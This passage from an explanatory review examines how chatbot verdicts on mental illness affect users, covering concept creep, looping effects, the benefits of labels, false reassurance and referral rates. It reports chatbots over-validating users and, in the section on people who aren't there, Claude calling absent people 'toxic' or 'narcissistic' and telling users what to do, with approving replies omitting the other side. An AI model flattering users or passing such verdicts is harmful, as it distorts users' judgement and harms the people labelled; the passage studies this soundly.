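The published cases of harm also offer little direct evidence of how these verdicts affect people's understanding of themselves, because a verdict on someone's personality or a diagnosis doesn't seem to have been central to them. Dohnány and colleagues cite media reports of suicide, violence and delusions among people with strong attachments to chatbots, and two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics.

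### When a whole population learns the labels

Concepts of mental illness were already broadening before chatbots arrived, a trend Haslam calls "concept creep". In *Public awareness of mental illness*, Haslam and Tse (2024) argue that people have become better at recognising mental illness but may have become worse at recognising its absence. Language models make a similar mistake, naming too many disorders when asked for a diagnosis.

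In 2023, Foulkes and Andrews proposed a related idea, the prevalence inflation hypothesis. They suggested that awareness campaigns lead some people to recognise real problems they had overlooked, and others to interpret ordinary distress as a disorder. For the second group, the label can become self-fulfilling. A student who decides that their nerves are an anxiety disorder may avoid giving talks, get no practice, and become more nervous.

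*Avoiding erroneous decisions*, a critique, says the hypothesis is plausible for awareness campaigns but the evidence for it is weak. *Secular trends in mental health problems among young people in Norway*, a review, cites experiments in which teaching young people to recognise symptoms didn't change their mental health. Similarly, the ADHD workshop changed what people believed about themselves but not their symptoms. The part of the hypothesis about avoidance and worsening health remains the least certain.

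The philosopher Ian Hacking described a slower process, which he called a looping effect. People learn how they are classified and change in response, and their new behaviour then changes the classification. His best-known example is multiple personality. When the diagnosis revived in the 1970s, patients typically had two or three personalities. Within about a decade the average was 17, and clinicians had come to expect many personalities. Hacking did not conclude that the patients were pretending or that their suffering wasn't real.

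Language models could extend this loop. They learn about disorders partly from people who describe themselves online, and users may learn from the models how someone with a particular disorder talks. If users then write that way, later models will recognise them more easily. This is conjecture, since Hacking's account is historical and nobody has measured such a loop with chatbots.

### What people gain from a label

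A diagnosis can also be a relief, especially for someone who has spent years believing they are lazy or weak. *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder* (Kaya, Savitskaya and Bloom, 2025) reviews how people respond to genetic explanations of depression. Patients in several studies felt less shame and self-blame, and some found it easier to talk to their families and ask for help. In one study, 92% of the people who received their result were pleased to have it, and none regretted it.

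Those people learned from a genetic test which version of a serotonin gene they carried. In 2019, Border and colleagues found in very large samples that this gene has no clear link with depression. The people who felt relieved by their results had therefore learned almost nothing about their risk. A chatbot's verdict could likewise make someone feel better even though it is wrong.

How someone explains a label also matters. Some patients who attributed their depression to biology expected less from treatment. But in studies that Kaya and colleagues review, a short video explaining that the effects of genes can change made people with symptoms more hopeful and more confident that they could manage their depression. Their confidence was still higher six weeks later. A chatbot could give such an explanation with any verdict and answer questions about it.

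Other people may also respond more kindly to someone who has a diagnosis. In *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health*, Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues (2024) described people whose symptoms were so mild that it was unclear whether they had a disorder. These are also the cases in which a chatbot could most easily reach either verdict. In the first of two experiments, 261 Americans read the descriptions with or without a diagnosis. With the diagnosis, they felt more empathy (3.43 compared with 3.15 on a five-point scale), saw more need for treatment (4.13 compared with 3.81) and thought the problems more likely to last (3.11 compared with 2.74). The effects came mainly from the description of bipolar disorder, perhaps because readers already knew what depression and anxiety look like.

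*I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analysed Reddit posts in which people wrote that ChatGPT helped them understand their mental states, prepare for therapy and plan difficult conversations. Some also complained that it validated them too much. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), users of AI companions said they saw themselves more clearly and had gained confidence. One couldn't tell whether this came from working through problems or from "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give". People who post about a chatbot or volunteer for interviews may not be typical users.

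People with an unnoticed disorder would benefit most, since a correct suggestion could lead them to treatment, support at work and other people with the same condition. They might otherwise go years without help. Even a fairly unreliable verdict can be useful if it leads to a proper assessment. If finding one true case justifies ten unnecessary assessments, then suggesting an assessment does more good than harm whenever the chance that the person has the disorder is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

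That calculation assumes an assessment is available. According to the World Health Organization's atlas for 2020, low-income countries had fewer than two mental health workers per 100,000 people, compared with more than 60 in high-income countries. People have the fewest alternatives to a chatbot where mental health workers are scarce. But a mistaken label can last for years where nobody can check it, so a verdict needs to be more accurate there to be worth giving.

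Extra referrals can also harm other people. *Managing the consequences of rising mental‐health awareness* describes how growing demand could fill services with people who have no disorder, so that some who do have one are missed. The paper adds that services may already have ways of limiting this.

### False reassurance

A chatbot can also harm someone by telling them that nothing is wrong. Take the earlier example of a chatbot with a sensitivity and a specificity of .80. If a quarter of the people who ask have the disorder, about 8% of those told they don't have it will have it. If half do, the figure is 20%.

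No one knows whether such answers delay treatment. In the KFF poll, most people who used AI for mental health didn't follow up with a professional, but many may not have needed one, and others may have lacked access. Finding out would require following people who got a reassuring answer and comparing them with similar people who didn't ask.

A chatbot can reduce the risk by telling people to see a professional, but how often it does so depends on the request. When prompts in *Curbside Chatbots* asked about apps, models gave this advice in 99% of replies about anorexia and 89% of those about a first episode of schizophrenia, but in only 55% for autism and 44% for adult ADHD. For prompts about ADHD medication, the rate was 88%. A low rate may be reasonable, because some prompts came from clinicians, and someone who wants an app to organise their day may already have a doctor. However, about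 40 of the 369 replies about a first episode of schizophrenia left out the advice, and early treatment matters a great deal for that condition.

### Verdicts on people who aren't there

A chatbot's verdict can also affect how users treat other people. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found some in which Claude called people "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told users what to do about the relationship. It doesn't give a rate for such labels. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, but the kinds of problems studied were more common in conversations about relationships.

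Some users acted on what the AI had told them or written for them. A few later regretted sending messages it had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their ratings at the time wouldn't have revealed the problem, because in feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm than to conversations in general.

The experiments on conflicts suggest one way such verdicts could do damage. The approving replies in the study by Cheng and colleagues were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A label may add to the damage, since readers in the experiment by Altmann and colleagues expected problems to last longer when they came with a diagnosis. Someone who decides that their partner has a personality disorder may see less point in talking things through. The diagnosis also made readers feel more empathy, but this may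 not apply to a partner called a narcissist, because the readers were judging strangers and "narcissist" is often an accusation, unlike "bipolar disorder".

Sometimes the label helps. A person whose partner frightens or controls them may first recognise the pattern when a chatbot describes it. A chatbot that repeatedly asks them to consider the partner's side could keep them in danger.
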